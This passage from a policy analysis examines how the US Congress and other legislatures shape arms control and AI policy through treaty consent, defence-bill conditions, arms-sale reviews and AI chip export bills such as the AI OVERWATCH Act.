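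Reagan's administration never carried out tests that depended on the broader reading. Nunn's review was one reason. Congress also used its control of spending, and allied governments objected. But without someone in the Senate who had access to the secret record and the patience to read it, members would have had only the administration's account.

### Ukraine's conditional yes

Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In May 1992 Ukraine's government signed a protocol that made the country a party to START I, an American-Soviet arms reduction treaty, and committed it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

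On 18 November 1993, the Ukrainian parliament approved START I with 13 conditions. It rejected the commitment to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the delivery vehicles and 42 percent of the warheads. It also asked for security guarantees, financial help and compensation for the nuclear material. The United States and Russia refused to treat this as ratification.

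On 14 January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine agreed to send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors, American aid and, once it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, security assurances. Ukraine's parliament dropped its main objections in February and approved joining the treaty in November.

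This looks like the case in Humphreys's model where a refusal reopens bargaining and brings a better offer. The timing fits, but the Ukrainian government had been asking for compensation and security guarantees well before November 1993, and much of the eventual deal was already under discussion. The parliament probably made these demands harder to dismiss, but there is much less reason to think it came up with them. The parliament also gave up a great deal, since the final agreement covered every warhead and the assurances fell short of the guarantees it had wanted.

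### Agreements that need no vote

A president who expects to lose in the Senate can choose another form of agreement. An executive agreement binds the country in international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. Some of these agreements rest on a statute or an earlier treaty, and others on the president's own constitutional powers, which most lawyers think cover only a limited range of subjects. The executive branch says it can make a political commitment on almost any topic.

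US presidents have used the treaty procedure less and less. Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in total in his first three and a half years (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, 2023). When a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

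Executive agreements have been far more numerous than treaties. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway sued the State Department for the memos it sends to Congress with each agreement, and obtained 5,689 from 1989 to 2017. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020) reports that most of the agreements lacked express authority from Congress. Almost a fifth of the memos cited laws that, in the three scholars' judgment, gave no plausible support for making an agreement.

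For their later study, the researchers collected more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements and more than 800 joint statements, mostly from the past three decades. The true total is much higher. The Defense Department alone identified about 6,000 documents that might be relevant to their request but had released only several hundred. By 2016, the last year for which they could compare the two, their incomplete count of nonbinding agreements was beginning to overtake the number of binding ones.

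Avoiding Congress is one of several motives for making nonbinding agreements. They are quicker to make and easier to adapt, and many foreign agencies can't sign anything else. They also suit fast-changing subjects. One antitrust official told the researchers that these agreements "can be thought of as trust-building exercises". But Bradley and colleagues conclude that the Obama administration insisted on nonbinding terms for the Iran deal and for its emissions target under the Paris climate agreement mainly because it could not have won consent for binding ones and lacked the power to make them alone.

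When a president makes an agreement without the legislature's approval, other governments can't tell how much support it has at home, and the next president can drop it more easily. A foreign government may therefore insist on a treaty. George W. Bush first proposed a nonbinding arrangement for the nuclear cuts that became the Moscow Treaty, but Vladimir Putin wanted a legal text, partly to be sure that Washington was firmly committed.

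Congress has responded mainly by asking for information. A 1972 law, the Case-Zablocki Act, required the State Department to report binding executive agreements to Congress. Since September 2023, the department has also had to report nonbinding agreements that could significantly affect foreign policy. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit that Congress ordered, found that the department reported 311 agreements of both kinds between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third of the reports were late, and one arrived about five months after the agreement.

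The duty does not cover nonbinding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, as the Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* points out. The Defense Department could therefore agree with a foreign defense ministry on how to test AI weapons, or on when a human must approve an attack, without having to tell Congress.

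### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty devoted to AI and open to countries around the world. Its parties agree to assess and limit the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to challenge harmful uses. It doesn't cover national defense, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

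The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October, the Dutch government's record of the treaty's status, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed only one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

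A country can leave the treaty unratified for two years without any legislator having opposed it. Governments often prepare changes to domestic law before they ask for consent. Switzerland's government announced in February 2025 that it would ratify, signed the following month and gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the necessary legislation. In Britain, ministers choose when to lay the treaty before Parliament, which starts the 21 days. In the United States, the Senate can't approve a treaty until a president submits it, and Trump's administration has shown little enthusiasm for international rules on AI.

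For frontier AI, how a government deals with private companies under the treaty may matter more than ratification. Each party must either apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application when it signed. Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would rely on its AI Act. A parliament that votes on the treaty without asking which option the government will take may not know whether it is approving a real constraint on AI developers or something much looser.

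### Summit declarations and the Manchester Compact

The AI summit declarations are political commitments. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognized that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together on the risks. At Seoul in May 2024, governments went a little further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither declaration obliged a government to regulate a company or stop a dangerous project. The United States took the same approach to military AI. More than 50 governments supported its 2023 declaration on responsible military use, which imposed no legal duties.

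There was a reasonable case for starting with non-binding declarations. Governments disagreed about the danger, and a treaty would have taken years to negotiate while the technology changed. China also signed the Bletchley declaration, and might not have signed a binding text. But the declarations gave other countries no evidence that Congress or Parliament would support restrictions, and Britain and the United States could later refuse to sign the Paris statement without having to withdraw from a treaty.

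The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026, which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. "We need to draw a line in the sand ..." (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If the compact is a political commitment, as G20 statements normally are, the 2010 Act won't apply and ministers can sign it without laying it before Parliament. Parliament would then have a say mainly if ministers needed a law to make companies disclose incidents or accept checks.

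### Routes for an American AI treaty

A US president who wanted an international agreement to limit frontier AI would have four main options.

| Route | Consent at home | Binding in international law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | two-thirds of senators present | yes | 34 senators can block it |
| Executive agreement that Congress approves by statute | majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 senators to end debate | yes | the House can block it too |
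| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | none | yes | covers few subjects |
| Political commitment | none | no | a successor can easily drop it |

Arms control has a precedent for the second route, approval by both chambers. Nixon submitted one of his 1972 agreements, a five-year limit on missile launchers, this way, and it passed the House by 329 votes to 7. For AI, this route has the practical advantage that the statute approving the agreement can also contain the rules for companies. A treaty would usually need a separate law for that, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

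The president's own authority would be a weak basis for limits on private AI training, since it covers matters such as recognizing governments and settling claims. The president has more authority over military AI, but a 1961 law bars the executive from obliging the country to accept militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or statute. Lawyers would have to settle whether an AI system counts as an armament. A political commitment avoids that question, and a president could carry out much of it through orders to the armed forces.

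If AI treaties follow the pattern of arms control, a president who had resisted AI regulation would find it easiest to win Senate consent for strict limits. One who had long campaigned for them would need endorsements from skeptical senators and might have to offer funding for military AI or domestic chip production in return. That funding could undo part of the agreement's benefit by speeding up work that the limits did not cover.

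Nuclear treaties are an imperfect guide to AI treaties, for a reason Kreps and colleagues note about trade. Few economic interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties, and the president knows more about the weapons than almost any senator does. AI companies, by contrast, have large sums at stake and know more about their own models than the president does. A senator who wanted an expert opinion on an AI treaty could get one directly from a company that the treaty would restrict.

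## Conditions attached to budgets and defence bills

Presidents can withhold a treaty from the Senate for years, but they need Congress to approve funding every year. The US government can't lawfully spend without appropriations acts, and the annual defense authorization sets military policy and recommends spending levels. A president who dislikes one section of such a bill has to accept it or veto the whole bill.

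### How a demand gets in, and where it drops out

A member can get a demand into a committee's draft or propose it as an amendment when the full chamber debates the bill. The House and Senate each pass their own version. Negotiators from both chambers then write a single text, either in a formal conference committee or, as has become common for the defense authorization, in private talks between committee leaders. Each chamber votes yes or no on that text.

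Many demands disappear in the final negotiations over a bill, where a few senior members decide and nobody records a vote. In August 1986, the House added a one-year halt to most nuclear tests to its defense bill. House leaders dropped the halt that October, as President Ronald Reagan prepared to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In return, Reagan promised to seek the Senate's consent to two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. More recently, negotiators dropped a plan to preempt state AI laws shortly before Congress passed the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

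The demands that survive differ greatly in force. A binding limit forbids an action or spending on it. A statement of policy says what the country should do but attaches no consequence. A reporting duty requires the executive to tell Congress something but does not change who makes the decision. Congress can add a penalty for not reporting. For example, Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate's draft would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives.

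### The 1992 halt to nuclear tests

By 1992 the House had voted several times to limit nuclear testing, but supporters had never won a majority in the Senate. The end of the Cold War brought them one. Russia and France had both suspended their tests, and Representative Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, said the Soviet collapse had "really forced the deciding votes".

On 4 June the House adopted Kopetski's amendment to the defense authorization by 237 votes to 167, as the League of Conservation Voters recorded. It would have halted nuclear tests for a year unless a former Soviet republic tested. The House also put a one-year halt into the bill that funded energy and water projects. Nuclear weapons belong to the Energy Department, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* still notes that their money comes from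 bills other than defense appropriations.

The energy bill also paid for the superconducting super collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas. President George H. W. Bush wanted it badly. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* on the House draft, the administration strongly objected to the halt in testing and complained that the committee had cut $166 million from its request for the collider.

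On 3 August, the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a version from Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and the majority leader, George Mitchell. It passed with 17 Republicans in favor, despite a veto threat and a letter from Defense Secretary Dick Cheney calling it "irresponsible". The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* links the surprising margin to Sam Nunn, who had announced that he would vote for the limits despite misgivings about details. On the same day, senators voted 62 to 32 to reject an attempt to restrict the collider's funds, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*.

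The House accepted the Senate's version on 24 September by 224 votes to 151, and the Senate gave final approval by voice vote. The House majority was about 60 percent, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a veto might well have held. But a senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times anonymously that the administration had reversed course that day, partly because of the collider. Texas was essential to Bush's reelection, and a veto would have stopped the collider's funding weeks before the election (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*).

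Bush signed the bill on 2 October. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), he welcomed the collider money, called the testing section "highly objectionable" and promised to seek new legislation allowing a modest number of tests.

Section 507 of U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5373* set up three stages:

- **October 1992 to June 1993.** No tests.
- **July 1993 to September 1996.** Tests only after the president had sent Congress a report and waited 90 days, during which Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval. The section allowed at most five tests in each reporting period and 15 in all. Most had to involve warheads with new safety features, such as explosives less likely to go off in an accident. One test in each period could check a weapon's reliability, if the president certified a vital need, and one could be British.
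- **After 30 September 1996.** No tests, unless another country tested.

Each yearly report also had to include a plan for a multilateral test ban by 30 September 1996. A president who wanted to test therefore had to tell Congress how the United States would end testing. The section also applied to money from "any other Act" and any later year, so unlike many spending conditions, it didn't lapse with the budget that carried it.

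### What the halt changed

Congress changed Bush's policy. The administration had argued until the day of the final vote that it needed at least six tests a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*. The last American test took place on 23 September, the day before that vote. The Soviet collapse explains why senators changed their minds, but it doesn't explain the halt by itself, because Bush had already taken it into account when he adopted tighter limits on testing that July. He still defended those limits as the soundest approach when he signed the bill.

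Congress's effect on Bill Clinton is harder to establish. He had campaigned for first restricting nuclear tests and then ending them, and as president he extended the moratorium and signed the test ban treaty (The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*). He might have done both without section 507.

The law did make Clinton's choice easier. If he sent no report, no test could take place, so officials who wanted a few more had to persuade him to act. He never used any of the 15 tests it allowed. The deadline may also have sped up the diplomacy. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the date Congress had set. Britain had no say in the law, but it had been testing in Nevada, and The Independent pointed out at the time that the law could end British tests there too.

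The legal prohibition on American nuclear tests ended in May 1998, when tests by India and Pakistan lifted it under section 507. By the time the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the moratorium was a presidential policy that a president could reverse. The collider had protected the test limits from a veto, but Congress cancelled it in October 1993 with about a fifth of it built, as Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports.

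### Votes for a missile

Congress can't easily write a negotiating position into law, but members can demand one in exchange for their votes. In late 1982 Congress withheld money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, until it had approved a plan for where to base the missile. Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. In April 1983 the commission recommended placing 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small missile with a single warhead, and basing arms control more on warheads than on missiles.

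A group of moderates then offered Reagan their votes for the MX if he took arms control more seriously. The group included Les Aspin and Al Gore in the House, and Nunn and the Republican William Cohen in the Senate. Reagan gave them written assurances in May, and both chambers released the money that month. In June he relaxed the limit on missile numbers in the American offer to Moscow. In October he added a version of "build-down", an idea Cohen and Nunn had promoted, under which each side would retire more than one old warhead for each new one it deployed.

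The evidence of influence here is good, because the changes can be compared with the 1982 offer and closely followed the members' demands. The Scowcroft commission had also recommended some of them, but Reagan had set it up because Congress was holding back the money. The members still got only an offer, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviets left the talks at the end of 1983, after the first new American missiles arrived in Europe, while the MX went ahead.

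Reagan's promises were not in a statute, so the moderates could enforce them only through the next vote on the MX missile. That gave them some leverage, since the MX needed new money every year. In 1985 Congress went further and set a binding limit of 50 missiles in silos, half the number the commission had proposed, and the limit held.

### A ban on exporting landmines

In October 1992, the same month as the test limits, Bush signed a defense authorization with a one-year ban on exporting antipersonnel landmines. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, both Democrats, had sponsored the ban, which Congress later extended. The executive soon sought similar limits abroad, promoting a 1993 UN resolution that called for export moratoriums. In 1994 Clinton told the General Assembly that the world should eventually eliminate these mines.

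But the export ban let the armed forces keep their own mines. In 1997 other governments negotiated a treaty, the Ottawa Convention, that required countries to give theirs up. The Pentagon wanted an exception for Korea, and Clinton did not sign the treaty because he failed to get acceptable terms. Congress had also voted in 1996 to halt most American use of the mines for one year, starting in 1999, but it backed away before then, after military commanders objected.

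The export ban changed what the United States said and, for a long time, what it sold, but not what American commanders could use, which was their main concern. In November 2024 the Biden administration departed from the restraint on transfers too, agreeing to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

### What Congress has written on military AI

Most of what Congress has enacted on military AI is unlike the test limits and the landmine ban. Section 1638, the fiscal 2025 provision on human control of nuclear weapons, is a statement of policy, and most of the other provisions on autonomous weapons require reports.

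The conditions concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone can exercise this judgment by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

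Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many of them speed up adoption. One sets a firm limit by banning certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it restricts who supplies the AI rather than how the military uses it.

The most ambitious provision, section 1535, requires a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee must write a policy for evaluating such systems and limiting their risks, including guardrails to preserve appropriate human decision-making. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings. The deadline for creating it was 1 April 2026. Three months later, there was no public evidence of whether it existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to disclose this.

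Section 1533 requires a common method for assessing the department's AI models, but the department must use it only on systems that have at least 500 users a year and are no longer in research or testing. A very capable model that a small team uses for something dangerous could therefore go unassessed.

The White House had little reason to oppose any of this. The administration strongly supported the final bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025). When President Donald Trump signed it, he stressed in the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025) that the bill wrote parts of more than a dozen executive orders into law.

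### The fiscal 2027 texts

The disagreement sharpened in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies.

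By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved rules of its own. The committee had never tried to regulate the military's use of AI in this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Its draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and forbid using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would also bar the military from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States.

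*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require operators to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft does not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

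Most of the text came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. Much of it would put into law a policy that the Pentagon adopted in 2023. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision, which Senator Mark Kelly had also promoted, would effectively override Trump's order if it survived. The Pentagon could still revise its directive, but could not set requirements weaker than the statute's. The draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it.

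The House version, section 1524, is looser and would leave the policy's content largely to the Pentagon. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and lists what the update must cover, including procedures to identify the human commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

| Provision | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act | reporting duty | a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 |
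| Fiscal 2025 act | reporting duty | yearly reports to the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1638 | statement of policy | nothing enforceable |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 | reporting duty | notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | duty to set standards | a method for assessing AI models by June 2027 |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1535 | duty to plan and report | a report on advanced AI by 31 January 2027 |
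| Fiscal 2027 House bill, section 1524 | duty to rewrite policy | a new policy within a year, if enacted |
| Fiscal 2027 Senate draft | binding limit | human judgment over force and no AI nuclear launch decisions, if enacted |

The administration objected even to the House version, section 1524. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), dated 21 July, called the section's language imprecise and objected to having to measure things like the degree of "human involvement". It said the section would discourage innovation and slow the deployment of weapons that would save American lives. The statement did not threaten a veto, and it "opposes" section 1524, whereas it "strongly opposes" a limit on building warships abroad.

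The complaint that human judgment is hard to measure has some merit. The 15 nuclear tests that Congress allowed in 1992 were easy to count, and seismographs could detect most violations. There is no agreed way to measure human judgment, and the Pentagon's directive has never clearly defined the "appropriate" level. The Senate's draft partly avoids this problem, because an inspector can check whether a weapon can be stopped and whether it records its targets. But the inspectors would work for the Pentagon, whose 2027 budget request would cut the responsible testing office by two-thirds.

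The bill has since stalled over a dispute unrelated to AI. On 14 July, a motion to begin debate in the Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026)). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked the motion in protest at the administration's handling of the war with Iran. This also delayed the bill's AI rules, most of which Democrats had written. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate still had only the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

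The Senate's AI rules would therefore still have to get through private talks between the two chambers, where the House's looser version and the White House's objections both count against them. Their supporters have some leverage because Trump wants the bill to authorize 18 ships, fund early work on a new battleship and make "Department of War" the Pentagon's legal name. The collider provided similar leverage over Bush in 1992, but he was then less than six weeks from an election, and Trump can't run again.

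## Blocking arms sales and AI chip exports

Congress has less power over exports than over spending. An arms sale goes ahead unless Congress blocks it, which usually takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Members who want to limit sales of AI chips to China face the same obstacle. In December 2026, they were close to getting around it by writing limits into the annual defense bill.

### How Congress reviews an arms sale

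Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major weapons sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. At first, Congress could block a sale by passing a resolution in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia, but the sale went ahead because President Ronald Reagan won the Senate vote, 52 to 48.

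The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in the immigration case *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A statute let the attorney general suspend a deportation and let either chamber of Congress alone cancel the suspension. In 1975 the House canceled the suspension for Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. The court ruled 7–2 that such a vote changed a person's legal rights and was therefore lawmaking. Under the Constitution, a law has to pass both chambers and then go to the president. The same reasoning applied to arms sales, so in 1986 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution to block a sale, which the president can veto.

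An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, which at full attendance is 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can protect the president's decision. The ruling lowered the support the president needs in one chamber from about half to a little over a third.

Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under this process, none of which blocked a sale. Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about planned sales in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before that notice, and committee staff can ask for classified briefings and raise concerns. If a committee's chair or its senior opposition member places a hold on the sale, the department generally waits until it has settled the objection. The executive can ignore a hold, however,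 because it is only a custom.

### Why one override succeeded

Senator Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, held up sales of precision-guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because of civilian deaths in Yemen. In May 2019, Donald Trump's first administration bypassed his hold by declaring an emergency, which under the act let it skip the review, and approved 22 sales worth about $8 billion. Both chambers passed three resolutions of disapproval. Trump vetoed them in July, and none of the Senate's three attempts to override the vetoes got more than 46 votes.

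In October 1986, by contrast, Congress overrode Reagan's veto of economic sanctions on South Africa's apartheid government, by 313 votes to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. The law banned new American investment in the country and many imports from it, including coal and steel.

The main difference was support from the president's own party. Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats in both years, so an override needed 20 Republican votes if every senator voted. Thirty-one Republicans voted to override in 1986, and Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the effort. In 2019, the most popular Saudi resolution won only seven Republican votes when it first passed the Senate.

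Reagan had also run out of alternatives. In 1985 he had stopped a sanctions bill by ordering milder measures himself. By autumn 1986, South Africa was under a state of emergency, the American campaign against apartheid had grown, and congressional elections were about five weeks away.

The same Congress had failed to stop Reagan from selling missiles to Saudi Arabia that June, so hostility to him doesn't explain the South Africa vote. The Senate first voted 73 to 22 to block the Saudi sale. Reagan then took the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the package and vetoed the resolution, and the override fell one vote short, at 66 to 34. At least seven senators had stopped opposing the sale. A president can often trim a sale until 34 senators will accept it. Reagan tried a similar compromise on South Africa, offering wider sanctions of his own before the October vote, but too few Republicans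 thought they were enough.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best chips for training and running AI models, and for several years both parties in Washington agreed on keeping them from China. Trump's second administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing export limits, and a few months later it reversed the decision.

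Congress tried to set its own limit through the fiscal 2026 defense bill. The Senate's version, passed in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. House and Senate negotiators dropped the act from the final bill in December, after what Khawam describes as lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

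Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to carry this out. It would decide case by case whether to license exports of the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, rather than presume denial. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers would keep the chips from the military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's American sales.

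### Whether the rule borrowed from the bill

Besides the cap, the January rule requires exporters to show that the United States has enough supply and that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. These requirements resemble those in the GAIN AI Act. If the administration took them from the act, Congress influenced policy without enacting anything.

The timing fits, since the Senate had passed the act about three months earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement to Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the licensing terms is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show where the terms came from. The administration also had its own reasons to include them, since American companies wanted more chips and critics were accusing it of helping China catch up. A draft written before the Senate vote that lacked the supply terms would be much better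 evidence.

Nvidia may also have influenced the terms. In December 2026 Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim said Teter had also testified to sharing drafts with Chinese companies (Lotz and Pantazi, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, 2026). If Teter's access extended to the January rule, some of its terms may reflect what Nvidia was willing to accept.

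Even if the supply terms did come from Congress, it influenced at most some details of a policy it had failed to stop. The rule is looser than the GAIN AI Act, which would have made exports depend on whether American buyers were still waiting. The rule's cap lets one chip go to China for every two sold in the United States, and the department can change it without a vote. The rule also made it easier to sell powerful chips to China, the opposite of what the act's sponsors wanted.

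### Two tiers of control

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January, with one member voting "present". Both members who voted against it were Republicans, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

The first tier, which covers chips such as the H200, follows the procedure for arms sales. At least 30 days before licensing a sale to China, Russia or another listed country, the Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. Congress could then block the license by joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution and would again need only 34 senators to sustain the veto. The administration would at least have to defend each sale in public, and the committees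 might in time develop something like the State Department's system of holds.

Under the second tier, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, with no exceptions or waivers. It would also have to refuse licenses for some less powerful chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design new products to fall just below the higher limit. A president who wanted to allow sales of any of these chips would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

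The committee's version would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until shortly after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. The limits defining each tier would then have stayed fixed for at least 24 months, most of the rest of Trump's term.

Some critics objected that the bill intruded on the president's control of foreign affairs. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied "Correct." The legal argument is weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and, as Khawam points out, the president controls exports mainly through powers that Congress has delegated by statute. Congress has taken some of that control back before. In the fiscal 1999 defense authorization, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles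 and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it worried about technology reaching China.

### The case for selling and the case against

The administration argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. In Sacks's view, strict controls helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers take customers from American companies, while sales preserve American leverage. Sales also bring revenue to the chipmakers and, through a 25 percent tariff, to the Treasury. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports a similar argument from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

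The bill's sponsors reply that China can't make enough good chips and that American sales would relieve the shortage. Khawam reports that the January cap would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. Some likely buyers have ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon lists Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, as a "Chinese Military Company". Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the exporters' certifications would be hard to verify because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China.

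China's conduct makes it hard to believe that sales would keep the country dependent on American chips. Beijing told companies not to buy the H20 and to pause their orders for the H200, and it has reportedly required companies that buy American chips to buy domestic ones too. It seems determined to replace American chips whether or not Washington sells them. On the other hand, a government desperate for chips would presumably have let companies buy more. Some analysts answer that Beijing was holding out for better terms.

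The production figures support the sponsors' argument in the short term. Huang's argument gets stronger over a longer period, because a ban would guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers while their chips improve. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia profits from selling to China, while American AI developers that favor restrictions, such as Anthropic, compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

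### Back into the defense bill

In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The same push included the Chip Security Act, which would help the government track where exported chips end up, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips. The Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

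Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that the two companies were lobbying the administration to have the provisions removed or softened, an approach that had worked against the GAIN AI Act. Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping that month, and Senate Democrats used the meeting to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

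Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, could still have kept the measures out, because the committee is responsible for export controls. On 3 December he signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That morning he opened a public hearing with Huang.

### The Nvidia hearings

Congress was investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally, and whether the Commerce Department had let it happen. Much of the inquiry concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, a woman suspected of having ties to Chinese intelligence.

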